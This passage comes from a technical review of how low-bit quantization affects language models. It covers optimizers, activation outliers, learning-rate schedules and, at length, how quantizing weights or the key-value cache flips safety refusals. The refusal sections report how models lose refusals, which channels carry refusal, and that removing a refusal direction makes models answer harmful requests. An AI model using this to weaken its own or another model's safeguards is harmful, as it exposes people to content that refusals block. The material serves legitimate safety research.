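| Shampoo | 63.05 | 59.26 | 62.76 | 63.88 |
| AdamW | 63.90 | 59.22 | 62.22 | 62.51 |
| Scion | 63.82 | 53.74 | 62.30 | – |
| PSGD | 61.47 | 52.11 | 60.50 | – |
| Muon | 64.63 | 50.00 | 62.32 | 47.75 |
| SOAP | 62.27 | 46.22 | 61.79 | – |

Outlier measures failed to predict the damage from quantization: across the 760-million-parameter models, neither the max-to-median ratio nor kurtosis correlated with accuracy after rounding. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy after rounding was 63.88 with Shampoo and 47.75 with Muon, although Muon had been the best optimizer before rounding. These models had the same loss before rounding, equivalent to a perplexity of about 13. Rounding raised perplexity to 38 for Shampoo, 43 for AdamW and roughly 17,000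 for Muon.

The ranking also changed with model size. AdamW came last of the six optimizers at 50 and 125 million parameters, and SOAP came first at 50 million. He et al. got their good 8-bit results for SOAP with a 125-million-parameter model, so those results may not carry over to larger models at 4 bits.

Simulating 4-bit rounding during training removed most of the differences between optimizers. At 1.5 billion parameters, Muon reached 67.08 and Shampoo reached 67.34. The training method also rotates the numbers and sets the limits at which they are clipped, so it deals with outliers itself. Even then, the optimizers' ranking before quantization poorly predicted their ranking afterward.

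### How errors build up from layer to layer

Vlassis and colleagues explain these results by following the error through the network. Let $h_\ell$ be the original activations after step $\ell$ of the computation, and let $\Delta h_\ell$ be the amount by which quantization has changed them. The relative damage at that point is

$$R_\ell = \frac{\|\Delta h_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell.$$

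Here $A_\ell$ is the error inherited from earlier steps, and $B_\ell$ is the new error from rounding at step $\ell$. The interaction term $C_\ell$ is positive when the two errors point in similar directions and negative when they partly cancel.

For a linear layer with weights $W$, the split is easy to write down. Let $E$ be the rounding error in the weights, $\varepsilon$ the error from rounding the activations, and $h^q$ the activations of the quantized network. Then

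$$\Delta h_\ell = \underbrace{\left(W + \tfrac{1}{2}E\right)\Delta h_{\ell-1}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{E\,\frac{h_{\ell-1} + h^q_{\ell-1}}{2} + \varepsilon}_{\text{new}}.$$

The halves appear because some of the change depends on both kinds of error at once, and the formula divides that part equally between them.

An outlier makes the step size coarser, which increases $\varepsilon$ and therefore the new error. But in the 760-million-parameter models, inherited error made up nearly all of the damage at almost every step. How fast it grows depends on the gain, $G_\ell = A_\ell / R_{\ell-1}$, which gives

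$$R_\ell = G_\ell R_{\ell-1} + B_\ell + C_\ell.$$

Suppose one model adds a new error of 0.01 at each of 20 steps, with a gain of 1 and no interaction, so its final error is 0.20. A second model has smaller outliers and adds only 0.005 per step, but its gain is 1.2, so its final error is 0.93, nearly five times as large.

In a linear layer, the gain exceeds 1 when the weights stretch the error more than they stretch the activations. Muon had the highest gain in linear layers, while AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. One possible reason is that Muon's updates are equally strong in all directions. If a layer stretches one direction by 10 and another by 1, and the activations lie along the first direction while the error is spread evenly over both, the gain is about 0.5. If the layer stretches both directions equally, the gain is 1. However, Park and colleagues note that Muon's update is a limiting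 case of Shampoo's, and Shampoo's gain was low, so this can't be the full explanation.

Outliers can still do harm, because inherited error is new error from earlier steps, amplified or reduced along the way. Halving the new error everywhere would halve the final error if the gains and the way errors interact stayed the same. But a different optimizer changes the gains as well as the outliers.

Czakó and colleagues found a close link between outliers and error within single layers. They rounded the weights and activations of LLaMA2-7B to 4 bits and found a correlation above 0.97 between each layer's output error and the variance of its activation channel sizes, after leaving out four layers with unusually large errors. They didn't measure perplexity or any other effect on the model's final output. Their result is compatible with the optimizer study, because a measure can predict the error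 each layer introduces without predicting how much error reaches the final output.

Vlassis and colleagues propose $R$ at the output as a better predictor, and it correlated strongly with accuracy. But they compared models of only one size. A developer also has to quantize the model to calculate $R$, and could just as well run the benchmarks at that point.

### Kurtosis in the Outlier-Safe models

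Park and colleagues changed other parts of training besides the optimizer. In their 100-billion-token runs, they added the parts of their method separately and together, which gives six models to compare. The table lists the models in order of kurtosis, with their average scores on ten benchmarks. The last two columns give scores with the weights, activations and key-value cache all quantized to 4 bits. The rotation in the final column spreads large values across channels inside the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention.

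| Model | Excess kurtosis | 16-bit | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | All 4-bit | All 4-bit, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| Muon and one added component | 703.23 | 40.0 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| Muon and one added component | 66.69 | 41.8 | 41.0 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
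| Full method | 0.04 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 38.9 |

(The added component is either single-scale normalization or the embedding matrices.)

With everything at 4 bits, five of the six models follow a consistent order in which lower kurtosis goes with a higher score. The exception is the model trained with Muon throughout. Its kurtosis was less than a quarter of that of the model that used Adam for its embeddings, but it scored lower (26.3 compared with 29.0). It also scored lower than the Adam model. The rank correlation across all six is about 0.66 in the expected direction, and a random ordering of six models would produce a correlation at least that strong in that direction roughly one time in eleven.

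Kurtosis predicts even less once the quantizer includes the rotation. The Adam model and the Muon model with Adam for its embeddings had similar kurtosis, but rotation added 9.4 points to the Muon model's score and almost nothing to the Adam model's. The Muon model then scored within half a point of the full method, despite its kurtosis of 1,575. Its outliers may be mainly in the feed-forward layers, where the rotation could spread them, while the Adam model also has outliers elsewhere.

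The lowest-kurtosis model still did best in both 4-bit columns. This may mean that removing nearly all outliers protects a model, while just having fewer does not reliably protect it. However, this interpretation is based on only one model at the low end of kurtosis.

### What could reconcile the two experiments

Vlassis and colleagues compared optimizers while keeping the architecture fixed. Park and colleagues found that changing only the optimizer did little, with a gain of 2.2 points when they kept Adam for the embeddings and a loss of 0.5 when they didn't. They saw large improvements only after they also changed normalization or embeddings. Both experiments suggest that Muon alone is a poor way to prepare a model for simple 4-bit rounding, although it did much worse than AdamW only in Vlassis and colleagues' study.

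The larger disagreement is about Adam. Vlassis's AdamW model with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 62.51 after quantization, while Park's Adam model fell to chance, as did most of the 12 public models in Park's comparison. Training length is one possible reason. Vlassis's 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained on 30 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. Park's models were trained on about 70 tokens per parameter in the smaller runs and 700 in the larger ones, and the public models on at least 200. *S2D* reported that outliers grow as AdamW training continues, so Vlassis's training may have ended before the outliers were large enough to cause this damage.

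Learning rates could also contribute. Vlassis and colleagues tried several rates for each optimizer and found that higher ones gave larger outliers with all six. Park and colleagues used 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. Rates aren't directly comparable between optimizers, but a lower one might have left their Adam model with fewer outliers. That wouldn't explain why the public models failed too.

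Vlassis and colleagues measured outliers at the output of the network's last block. The feed-forward layers in their models use an activation function that squares positive values, so a value ten times larger than its neighbours becomes 100 times larger. The models trained with Muon could therefore have had severe outliers inside these layers that the measurement missed. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test with Park's feed-forward rotation.

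The key-value cache is an unlikely explanation. Park and colleagues rounded it and Vlassis and colleagues didn't, but leaving it at 16 bits improved the full method's score only from 37.5 to 37.9.

Better quantizers narrow the differences between models. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates a finished model before rounding it, as SpinQuant does. With weights, activations and cache at 4 bits, it raised LLaMA2-70B's perplexity by at most 0.47. Park's trillion-token models differed widely after simple rounding, but with QuaRot their perplexities were 16.62 for the Adam model and 14.38 for the outlier-safe model.

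Rotation doesn't fully solve the problem. *OffQ* (2026) describes this all-4-bit setting as unreliable even with the best rotation methods, because the rotated activations vary too widely. Czakó and colleagues found that in two layers of LLaMA2-7B with massive activations, rotation produced more error than leaving the activations unrotated. The few extreme values were so large that spreading them over all the channels still left a coarse quantization step.

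### When only the weights have 4 bits

In Park's table, the full method has its largest advantage over Adam when the activations have 4 bits. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the full method scored 40.6 and Adam 39.7, a difference of 0.9 points. With everything at 4 bits, the full method scored 37.5 and Adam 26.8, a difference of 10.7 points.

Benchmark averages may understate the benefit at 8-bit activations, where perplexity rose from 11.4 to 21.6 for the Adam model and only from 11.2 to 12.2 for the full method. But the Muon model with a kurtosis of 1,575 reached 13.8, so most of the improvement came without a large reduction in kurtosis.

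The usual GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF downloads leave activations at 16 bits, a setting missing from Park's table. Nrusimha and colleagues' results suggest that suppressing activation outliers helps these models very little, so it may not prevent the refusal losses Kadadekar found in several of them.

Activation outliers can still matter when only the weights are quantized, because each weight's rounding error is multiplied by an activation. If a channel's activation is 50, an error of 0.01 in one of its weights changes the output by 0.5. AWQ was designed largely to protect such weights.

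Yet *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the documents with the largest quantization errors had fewer outliers in the residual stream than other documents did, the opposite of what this example suggests. The study ran 10,000 web documents through four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured how much 3-bit and 4-bit weight quantization worsened the prediction of each document. Different quantization methods tended to produce large errors on the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors.

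The normalization layers explain this reversal. They divide a token's activations by their root mean square, so one huge value shrinks all the others. Suppose 99 channels have a value of 1 and one has a value of 30. The root mean square is 3.16, and normalization reduces the ordinary channels to 0.32. Without the outlier, they would stay at 1, and errors in their weights would do about three times as much damage. The outlier itself often does little harm, because the layer also multiplies each channel by a learned factor, which tends to be smallest for the channels with the largest outliers.

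Chang and colleagues' result shows that outliers in the residual stream don't cause weight-only quantization to fail on its hardest inputs. But they compared documents within ordinary models, and training a model without outliers would also adapt its other weights, so the result doesn't show that such a model would do worse.

Their experiments also support the idea that inherited error dominates. Restoring the last seven layers of a 3-bit Mistral model to 16 bits improved perplexity on the worst documents only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 for the original model, because the activations reaching those layers were already too inaccurate for exact weights to help much. Perplexity fell further, to 6.05, when they kept every weight at 3 bits but replaced the outputs of the feed-forward layers in the upper half of the network with those of the original model.

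### Learning-rate decay

Most training runs lower the learning rate toward the end so the model can settle into a better solution. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that lowering the rate makes models harder to quantize. They applied GPTQ at 3 and 4 bits to hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

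The clearest result came from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate constant for around 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it. The relative increase in loss from 4-bit rounding grew early in training and then stayed fairly flat for most of the constant phase. As the learning rate fell, it jumped far above its earlier level, while the unquantized model kept improving.

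The shape of the loss around the trained weights may explain the jump. If training has brought the model close to a minimum, a small change $\Delta$ in the weights increases the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta,$$

where the Hessian matrix $H$ measures how steeply the loss curves in each direction. For independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$ in every weight, this averages to $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\text{tr}(H)$, where $\text{tr}(H)$, the trace, is the total curvature. In a 160-million-parameter model, the trace stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when it fell, much as the quantization error did.

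Higher peak learning rates had the reverse effect. Among models with similar validation loss, those trained at higher rates degraded less under 3-bit and 4-bit rounding. Rounding moved their weights further, but the loss curved less steeply around those weights, so the larger error did less damage. Neither an outlier measure nor the overall size of the error would have predicted this.

Developers can also reduce the damage by averaging checkpoints. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the weights of several checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate. At 16 bits, the averaged model was slightly worse than a model whose learning rate had decayed, but at 3 bits it was better than every model they compared it with. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, also helped, but less than the learning rate did.

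These recommendations could conflict with suppressing outliers. Higher learning rates made weight-only quantization easier in these experiments, but they increased activation outliers in the optimizer study. A developer who chooses a high rate to help weight-only quantization might therefore make the model harder to run with 4-bit activations.

### Whether longer training makes quantization harder

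In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and found that damage increased with the number of training tokens and decreased with model size. Extrapolating, they warn that low-bit copies of future models trained on over 100 trillion tokens may perform poorly.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues object that such comparisons mix up training length with the learning rate, because checkpoints from one run usually differ in both. To separate them, they trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant rate and lowered the rate after 12, 28, 46, 64, 82 or 100 billion tokens. The finished models had similar quantization errors, although the longest run used about eight times as much text as the shortest.

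They also repeated a 2024 experiment in which Kumar and colleagues had found that quantization did more damage to models trained on more data. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, damage again rose with the number of training tokens. When they kept the rate constant for most of training and lowered it only at the end, damage no longer rose in the 160-million-parameter model and rose more slowly in the 70-million-parameter model.

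So the learning rate seems to explain much, but perhaps not all, of the apparent effect of training length. The remaining increase in the smallest model fits Ouyang's finding that quantization damages small, heavily trained models most. The controlled experiments also used very small models. SmolLM3's long flat phase suggests the result extends to larger ones, but nobody trained SmolLM3 to completion at several different lengths.

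Later training also changes how much quantization damages a model. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each stage of its development. Training on long texts reduced the damage, a stage that taught general reasoning greatly increased it, and fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences reduced it again. The released model, a weighted average of the preference-trained model and an earlier checkpoint, was damaged less than either. A developer who tests quantization at the end of pretraining would therefore have to repeat the test on the finished chat model.

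## Whether refusal is carried by outlier channels

Outlier measures predict general damage from quantization poorly, but refusal may not follow the same pattern. The effect of outlier suppression on refusal depends on which channels carry the information a model uses to refuse. If ordinary channels carry it, suppression should help, because an outlier on the same quantization grid makes their rounding coarser. If the outlier channels carry it, suppression might destroy the information or force the model to encode it another way.

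The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that rounding the key-value cache can make models stop refusing some requests while perplexity barely changes. They tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, rounding only the cached keys and values and leaving the weights at 16 bits. Their 1,894 prompts included harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, an instruction-following test, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous.

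### Refusals and perplexity with a rounded cache

The table gives results for the 520 AdvBench prompts, with one quantization step size per token. The flip rate is the share of prompts refused by the original model that the quantized copy answers.

| Model | Cache bits | Perplexity, 16-bit → rounded | Prompts refused, 16-bit → rounded | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
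| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3 | 6.43 → 30.96 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 7.73 → 11.72 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 7.73 → 2,589 | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 | 6.52 → 6.90 | 99.0% → 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |

The models fail at very different bit-widths. Gemma-2-9B still refuses almost everything at 3 bits, while Qwen-2.5-7B is already badly damaged at 6 bits, with a perplexity of 1,803.

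Rounding Mistral-7B to 4 bits mostly changed which harmful requests it refused, not how many. The original model refused 328 of the 520 prompts. The 4-bit copy answered 50 of those and refused 44 that the original had answered, so 18% of the prompts changed label but the refusal rate fell by just 1.2 points. Mistral is the main example of a loss that perplexity misses, because its perplexity rose by only 3% and the flip rate counts changes in only one direction. The result is good evidence that behavior can change without a large rise in perplexity, but weak evidence that the copy was less safe overall. Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a real loss, with 17 points fewer refusals, though its perplexity also rose by 26%.

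LLaMA-3.1-8B seems to show the opposite, because it kept its refusals while its perplexity rose to 31. It kept them partly because it refused more prompts overall, with refusals of safe XSTest prompts rising from 7.6% to 30.4%. Its flip rate on HarmBench was 12.0%.

The largest losses were easy to notice from perplexity, which rose to nearly five times the original or more whenever a model lost more than 40% of its AdvBench refusals. Some of these results are hard to interpret. At 4 bits, the classifier labeled only 10% of Qwen's replies to harmful AdvBench prompts as refusals, but 97.2% of its replies to safe XSTest prompts. Qwen's perplexity was near 45,000, so it should hardly have been able to write a coherent refusal or a coherent answer. Yet human annotators, who counted nonsense as refusal, found about the same AdvBench flip rate as the classifier in a small sample.

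### How a shared range coarsens a channel

Xu and colleagues derive a formula for how much rounding error a channel avoids by having its own grid. Let $R_c$ be the range of values in channel $c$, and let $R$ be the largest range of any channel in the layer. If all channels share one $b$-bit grid, the step size is $R/(2^b-1)$. The variance of every channel's rounding error, the step squared divided by 12, is then

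$$\frac{R^2}{12\,(2^b-1)^2}.$$

A channel with its own grid has $R_c$ in place of $R$. If $S$ is the set of channels that matter for refusal, separate grids remove this share of their squared error:

$$1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S}\frac{R_c^2}{R^2}.$$

With a shared range of 100 and 4 bits, the step is 100/15 = 6.67 and the variance is 3.70. If training cuts the shared range to 10, the step falls to 0.667 and the variance to 0.037, a hundredth of what it was.

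On the original grid, a refusal channel with a range of 5 spans less than one step, so its values collapse onto one or two grid points. (The variance formula is inaccurate in such cases.) On the finer grid, the channel spans 7.5 steps, enough to distinguish weak values from strong ones.

If a refusal channel sets the quantization range, shrinking that channel during training does not reduce its error relative to its own size. The channel spans 15 steps whether its range is 100 or 10. Reducing the range from 100 to 10 makes the errors ten times smaller, but it also makes the channel's values ten times smaller.

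The formula gives 99.75% for the channel with a range of 5 and zero for the channel that sets the range. If refusal depends on one channel of each kind, the result is about 50%. An intermediate value could therefore mean that refusal partly overlaps with the outliers.

This reasoning doesn't explain why refusal should fail before perplexity worsens, so Xu and colleagues add an argument about signal strength. If noise is equally strong in every direction, the refusal directions are more vulnerable than average only when activations are weaker along them. They say these directions are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable, but this figure assumes that activations along them have between a hundredth and a thousandth of the average energy. They chose this assumption to fit the observed gap between perplexity and refusal, so the gap isn't evidence for it.

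### Testing where refusal sits

To find out which situation applies to a given model, they first rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits and found the layer where this flipped the most refusals. At that layer, they compared a single step for all channels with a separate step for each channel. Their measure, per-channel reduction (PCR), is

$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with a step per channel}}{\text{flip rate with one shared step}}.$$

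In Mistral-7B, rounding layer 3 with one step size shared across channels flipped 34.2% of refusals. Using separate step sizes lowered this to 7.9%, a relative reduction (PCR) of 76.9%. A high PCR suggests that outliers caused most of the flips by making the rounding grid coarser for other channels.

Xu and colleagues describe three ways in which refusal can fail:

- Outliers coarsen the grid, and the channels that carry refusal lose their detail. PCR is high.
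- The channels that carry refusal are themselves outliers, so finer grids help little. PCR is low.
- Refusal depends on many layers, and damage builds up even if each layer loses little. PCR at one layer can then be misleading.

They also rounded only some of the channels at the chosen layer and left the others at 16 bits. The outliers here are the 5% of channels with the largest activations. The last four columns show flip rates.

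| Model | PCR | All channels, shared step | All channels, own steps | Outliers only | Other channels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.6% | 51.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5% | 33.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 34.2% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 19.6% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | 68.8% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 50.0% |
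| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 8.8% |

DeepSeek-7B is the clearest example of outliers coarsening the grid. Rounding all the channels together flipped 16 of its 48 refusals. Rounding the outliers alone flipped none, and rounding the other channels alone flipped one, so most of the damage came from the two groups sharing a quantization step. Qwen-2.5-72B shows the same pattern.

Qwen-2.5-7B is the model most likely to carry refusal in its outlier channels. Rounding those channels flipped 31.2% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% of channels flipped only 6.2%. But rounding everything except the outliers flipped even more, so refusal can't depend on the outliers alone.

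A separate test of Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used model-serving program, also suggests that the model's large values matter for refusal. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with an 8-bit floating-point cache, compared with 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit integer cache. The floating-point cache keeps small values fairly accurate but rounds large ones coarsely. Near 100, neighbouring values in this format are 16 apart, while an 8-bit integer grid covering a range of 100 has a step of 0.39. A more precise floating-point format reduced the loss to 7.1%. These large values may well matter for everything Qwen does, since its perplexity also worsens sharply at moderate bit-widths.

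None of the eleven models had a PCR below 30%, the threshold below which Xu and colleagues would conclude that refusal sits mainly in outlier channels. The lowest value, 50% for Yi-1.5-9B, comes from eight flips with a shared step and four with separate steps. In a later test with 200 AdvBench prompts, Yi's PCR was 89.9%, and eight of the ten models tested scored 80% or more. At least in these models, sharing a step seems to cause most of the damage to refusal at the low precision tested.

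The evidence for the third kind of failure is weaker. Xu and colleagues use this kind of failure to explain why giving each group of 64 channels its own step increased LLaMA-3.1-8B's flip rate by 45.8% in one test, despite the model's PCR of 70%. But rounding a single layer flipped more than 10% of refusals for only three of LLaMA's 32 layers. Mixtral-8x7B had 19 such layers out of 32, and smaller groups cut its flip rate by 78.8%.

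### Reducing the effect of outliers without retraining

Of the methods in the study, rotating the keys and values before rounding is the closest to outlier suppression. The table shows AdvBench flip rates with and without rotation.

| Model | PCR | 4-bit | 4-bit, rotated | 2-bit | 2-bit, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 15.2% | 10.7% | 80.2% | 47.3% |
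| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | 90.3% | 78.6% | 80.2% | 92.4% |

With rotation, Gemma-2-9B recovered all of its refusals at 2 bits. Its perplexity without rotation was about 2,600, so rotation probably repaired the model as a whole, including its refusals. Rotation made refusal worse in Qwen-2.5-7B at 2 bits, which Xu and colleagues expected because rotation would dilute the outliers that carry refusal. But rotation improved refusal at 4 bits, and the 2-bit model's perplexity was already above 50,000 without it. The apparent harm therefore comes from changing a model that was already broken.

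KIVI, a published method that gives each channel of the keys its own quantization step and uses small groups for the values, did not increase the flip rate in any of the eight models tested. In Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, it reduced the rate from 90.3% to 13.8%, a much larger reduction than one would expect from a PCR of 54.5%.

Xu and colleagues emphasize that PCR correctly predicted whether KIVI would help each model. But KIVI helped wherever there was a clear loss to repair, so guessing that finer grids always help would have worked equally well. PCR predicted the size of the benefit poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.14 between PCR and recovery across the eight models. DeepSeek-7B had the second-highest PCR but recovered only 22.1% of its lost refusals at 2 bits, while Mistral-Small-24B recovered 97.2% with a PCR of 75%.

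Protecting whole layers worked very well for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Keeping the cache of its first two layers at 16 bits reduced its 4-bit flip rate to 1.9% and used 7% more memory. For that model, which layers are rounded matters far more than the average rounding error.

### Refusal in the residual stream

Most methods for suppressing outliers act on the residual stream or each layer's inputs, not on the cache. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in the residual stream of four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. They didn't quantize the models or compare refusal with activation outliers, but their measurements help narrow down where refusal can be.

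They computed a refusal direction for each model and kept only as many of its largest coordinates as they needed to account for 95% of its squared length. This took 51% to 54% of the channels, more than a thousand in each model. Removing the activations' component along this shortened direction made the models answer harmful requests almost as often as removing their component along the full direction did.

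In these four models, no small group of coordinates accounts for most of the refusal direction's length, as one would if a few outlier channels carried most of the direction. This is the best available evidence against the idea that refusal is carried mainly by outlier channels, although it applies to only one direction at one layer of each model.

Siu and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently, arguing that refusal is sparse and aligned with particular channels because only half of the channels are needed. But in a vector with normally distributed coordinates, the largest 55% or so account for 95% of the squared length, so the refusal direction is hardly sparser than a random one. Their control experiment doesn't settle the question either. They randomly rotated the refusal direction, left the activations unchanged, and found that the rotated direction had little effect. Removing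 the rotated direction would probably do little whichever channels it used, because it is a different direction.

The refusal directions have a few unusually large coordinates, from one in Phi-4-mini to eight in Qwen3-4B. A large coordinate means that a channel's average activation differs greatly between harmful and harmless prompts. Such channels could also have extreme activations, but don't have to. A channel with the same huge value for every prompt has a coordinate of zero. Massive activations are nearly constant, so they should contribute little to the refusal direction. The model may still need them as constants to refuse, as it does for everything else.

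No published study appears to have compared the refusal direction with outlier channels directly, by measuring how much of the direction's squared length lies in the largest activation channels. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that, for a direction unrelated to refusal, the twenty largest outlier channels in the last layer held 10% to 23% of the squared length, compared with 0.8% for a direction spread evenly over all channels.

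The refusal direction also doesn't account for every failure. A quantized model might fail to recognize that a request is dangerous, or it might recognize the danger and comply anyway. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Alarm* that these two failures look the same in the model's reply. They try to distinguish them by reading the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it replies, and they apply this method to six models with 16-, 8- and 4-bit weights. A model could still use the outlier channels to recognize danger even if refusal doesn't depend on them.

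The evidence is even weaker for weights. Kadadekar found larger rounding errors in safety-associated neurons, but this doesn't show whether those neurons share their quantization grids with unusually large weights.

### What to expect from a model trained without outliers

The models in the cache study were all ordinary finished models, and none had been retrained to remove outliers. Any prediction about a model retrained this way is therefore an inference from the results above.

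If outliers harm refusal mainly by enlarging the quantization step, suppressing them during training should help. The benefit should be largest when many channels share one step size and each value has few bits, and small when each channel or small group already has its own step size. The refusal channels must also keep roughly their old range, because if training shrinks them as much as the outliers, they will span no more steps than before.

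Outlier suppression also has to reach the numbers whose rounding damages refusal. Rounding the keys alone caused 76% to 102% of the damage to refusal in eight of the nine models that Xu and colleagues studied most closely. A layer computes its keys by multiplying its inputs by a weight matrix, and this multiplication can create outliers even when the inputs have none. The keys in Park and colleagues' outlier-safe model seem to round well, since a 4-bit cache degraded the model very little, but that model had never learned to refuse.

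If outlier channels carry refusal, it is hard to predict whether refusal would survive quantization in a model trained without them, because that model would have to encode the same information differently. It might spread the information over many ordinary channels that round well, or encode it in small differences that rounding erases. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes earlier findings that removing outlier channels from a trained model significantly reduces its performance. This suggests that these channels can hold useful information, but a model trained without them could learn to store it elsewhere.

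Training may also recreate extreme values elsewhere in the model. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), researchers gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected part of the residual stream for their answers. Massive activations reappeared in the protected part, and pressure to keep it sparse made them larger. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Park and colleagues trained models without massive activations. But a developer who finds no outliers in one part of a model should check the others before assuming that refusal will survive quantization.

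If refusal depends on many layers, smaller errors should still help preserve it, though perhaps not enough. In Siu and colleagues' models, removing the refusal direction from the outputs of 10 to 13 attention and feed-forward layers produced most of the effect on refusal. The attention layers, which read the cache, made the largest individual contributions to the direction.

Suppose again that a model switches to complying when the total shift exceeds 1, and that each of 33 layers adds an independent random shift with a standard deviation of 0.2. One layer alone would almost never cause the switch. The total shift has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √33 = 1.15, so the model complies with about 19% of the prompts it used to refuse. Halving every layer's shift reduces this to 4%. If all the layers instead shift in the same direction on any given prompt, the total has a standard deviation of 6.6,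 and halving every layer's shift reduces compliance only from 44% to 38%.

In real models, errors from different layers don't simply add up. When Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of Mistral-7B's first four layers to 3 bits, 81.6% of its refusals flipped, but when they rounded the cache of all 32 layers, only 60.5% did. Some of the later errors apparently offset the earlier ones, so reducing the error in every layer won't necessarily preserve more refusals.

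## Whether the size or the pattern of rounding error changes refusal

Two rounding errors of equal size can push the same weights in different directions, so one might make the model refuse less while the other makes it refuse more. The smaller errors that quantization-friendly training aims for therefore may not reliably protect refusal.

Kaya separated the size of the rounding error from its pattern in an experiment on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). The experiment compared ordinary 4-bit copies with artificial copies whose weights differed from the original weights by the same amount but in a different pattern.

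### Two shifts in opposite directions

The 4-bit copies had 16-bit activations and a separate quantization grid for every 64 weights. Kaya gave each copy and its 16-bit original the same prompts under two conditions. In the first, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it then continued. In the second, it received one of 400 adversarial prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. A language model judged whether each reply complied with the request. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data for them, but kept the plan in a private repository rather than a public registry.

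Even a trivial change to the weights alters many individual replies, so Kaya used 8-bit copies as a baseline. None of them changed the compliance rate significantly after correction for the number of tests.

The compliance rate did change in two of the 4-bit copies. With the opening supplied, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of the requests, up 6.2 points from 18.0% (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). On the adversarial prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down 10.3 points from 45.0% (interval 6.2 to 14.0). Neither model changed clearly in the other condition, and Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly in either.

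Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the first condition by hand, without seeing which copy wrote each reply. Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points under these labels, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The two estimates probably differ because the test cut replies off at 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to require the harmful content itself. The shift is in the same direction under both sets of labels, but Kaya was the only human annotator.

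Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same adversarial style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Since refusal rates shifted in both directions among models of similar size, it isn't surprising that audits of different copies disagree.

### Errors of equal size

Let $E = Q(W) - W$ be the rounding error in a weight matrix $W$. In these 4-bit copies, the norm of $E$ was about 9% of the norm of $W$. Kaya built 16-bit models with the weights

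$$W + aE$$

and varied $a$. With $a = 1$, the weights match those of the 4-bit copy, and the model reproduced both shifts (+4.8 and −10.7 points). With $a = -1$, every error has the opposite sign. Six more models per shift had errors of the same size in a random pattern. In three, Kaya shuffled the real errors within each group of 64 weights, and in the other three replaced them with noise from a bell curve.

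For each model, the table gives the shift in compliance, in points, under the condition where that model had shifted. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood per token on the original model's replies to harmless prompts.

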